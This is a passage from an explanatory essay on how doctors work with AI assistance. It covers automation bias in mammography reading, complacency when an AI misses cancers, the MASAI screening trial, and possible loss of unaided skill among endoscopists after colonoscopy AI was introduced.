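The benefit of dividing the cases may not last. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some cases to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. But their estimate is for untrained fact-checkers, and a radiologist who can see a patient's history has more to add.

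### When the advice is wrong

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI too little weight, but radiologists can underuse good advice and still show automation bias, meaning that they are badly misled by bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each scan. It was right for the first ten scans, then wrong for 12 of the next 40.

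| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced group gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones and did not test ratings made without a suggestion, so some of the gap may reflect harder scans. The supposed AI was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the results show how much damage a wrong suggestion can do but not how often this happens in practice.

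A more recent experiment comes closer to measuring complacency. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that radiologists caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. The radiologists also looked at these scans less often and for less time.

This could have been dangerous in MASAI, where a single radiologist read 92% of the AI group's scans and could see their low or moderate scores. There was no large rise in interval cancers, which suggests that the AI made few enough errors, or helped enough elsewhere, to make up for any loss of checking. But Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may rely on the AI too much over time, and the trial recruited for only 20 months.

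According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system produces its results and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The chest X-ray experiment casts doubt on the first suggestion, because its radiologists saw probabilities and still combined them badly with their own opinions.

### Endoscopists without their AI

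During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when endoscopists who are used to this help have to work without it.

One study covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether it used AI. In the three months before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 examinations without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

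This was an observational study, with no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would tend to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London cautioned that factors other than AI might explain the drop. Workload could be one of them, because the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

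Even if AI caused the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and three months seems a short time to lose a skill. They may instead have grown used to waiting for the marks and searched less actively without them. Better instructions might correct that habit. There is also evidence against deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings a reassuring signal.

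If the effect is real, using AI in some examinations made doctors worse at the others. Allocating work case by case would not account for this, because it compares the AI with the doctor on each case and treats the doctor's ability as fixed. The effect fits the argument that automation changes people's strengths as well as their tasks.

Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If AI adds this to the old rate of 28.4%, a centre's overall detection rate is higher than before once it uses AI in more than about 43% of examinations. If AI adds it to the reduced rate of 22.4%, the threshold is 74%. A hospital could account for the drop in unaided detection when deciding how to use AI by regularly measuring how well its doctors work without it.

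The same effect could have distorted MASAI. Its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so the same people worked both with and without AI. If using AI had made them worse at reading scans without it, the standard group's results would have been worse and the AI would have looked better than it was. But that group's detection rate was 5.0 per 1,000 women, about the same as the programme's usual rate, so there is no sign of this.

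### What carries over to other work

These results are most useful for jobs made up of separate cases that can wait, such as insurance claims or applications. A machine can score each case before anyone looks at it, and a person can take up a difficult case without knowing about the earlier ones. Someone can also check a sample of the machine's decisions later, although finding a missed cancer this way takes years.

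Flying an aircraft or controlling a steam generator is a continuous task, not a series of separate cases. If an autopilot handles everything until it becomes uncertain, the pilot takes over at a hard point in the flight and has to work out how the aircraft got there. A feedwater controller that masks a leak may also report no uncertainty, so handing over only when the controller is uncertain would bring in the operator too late.
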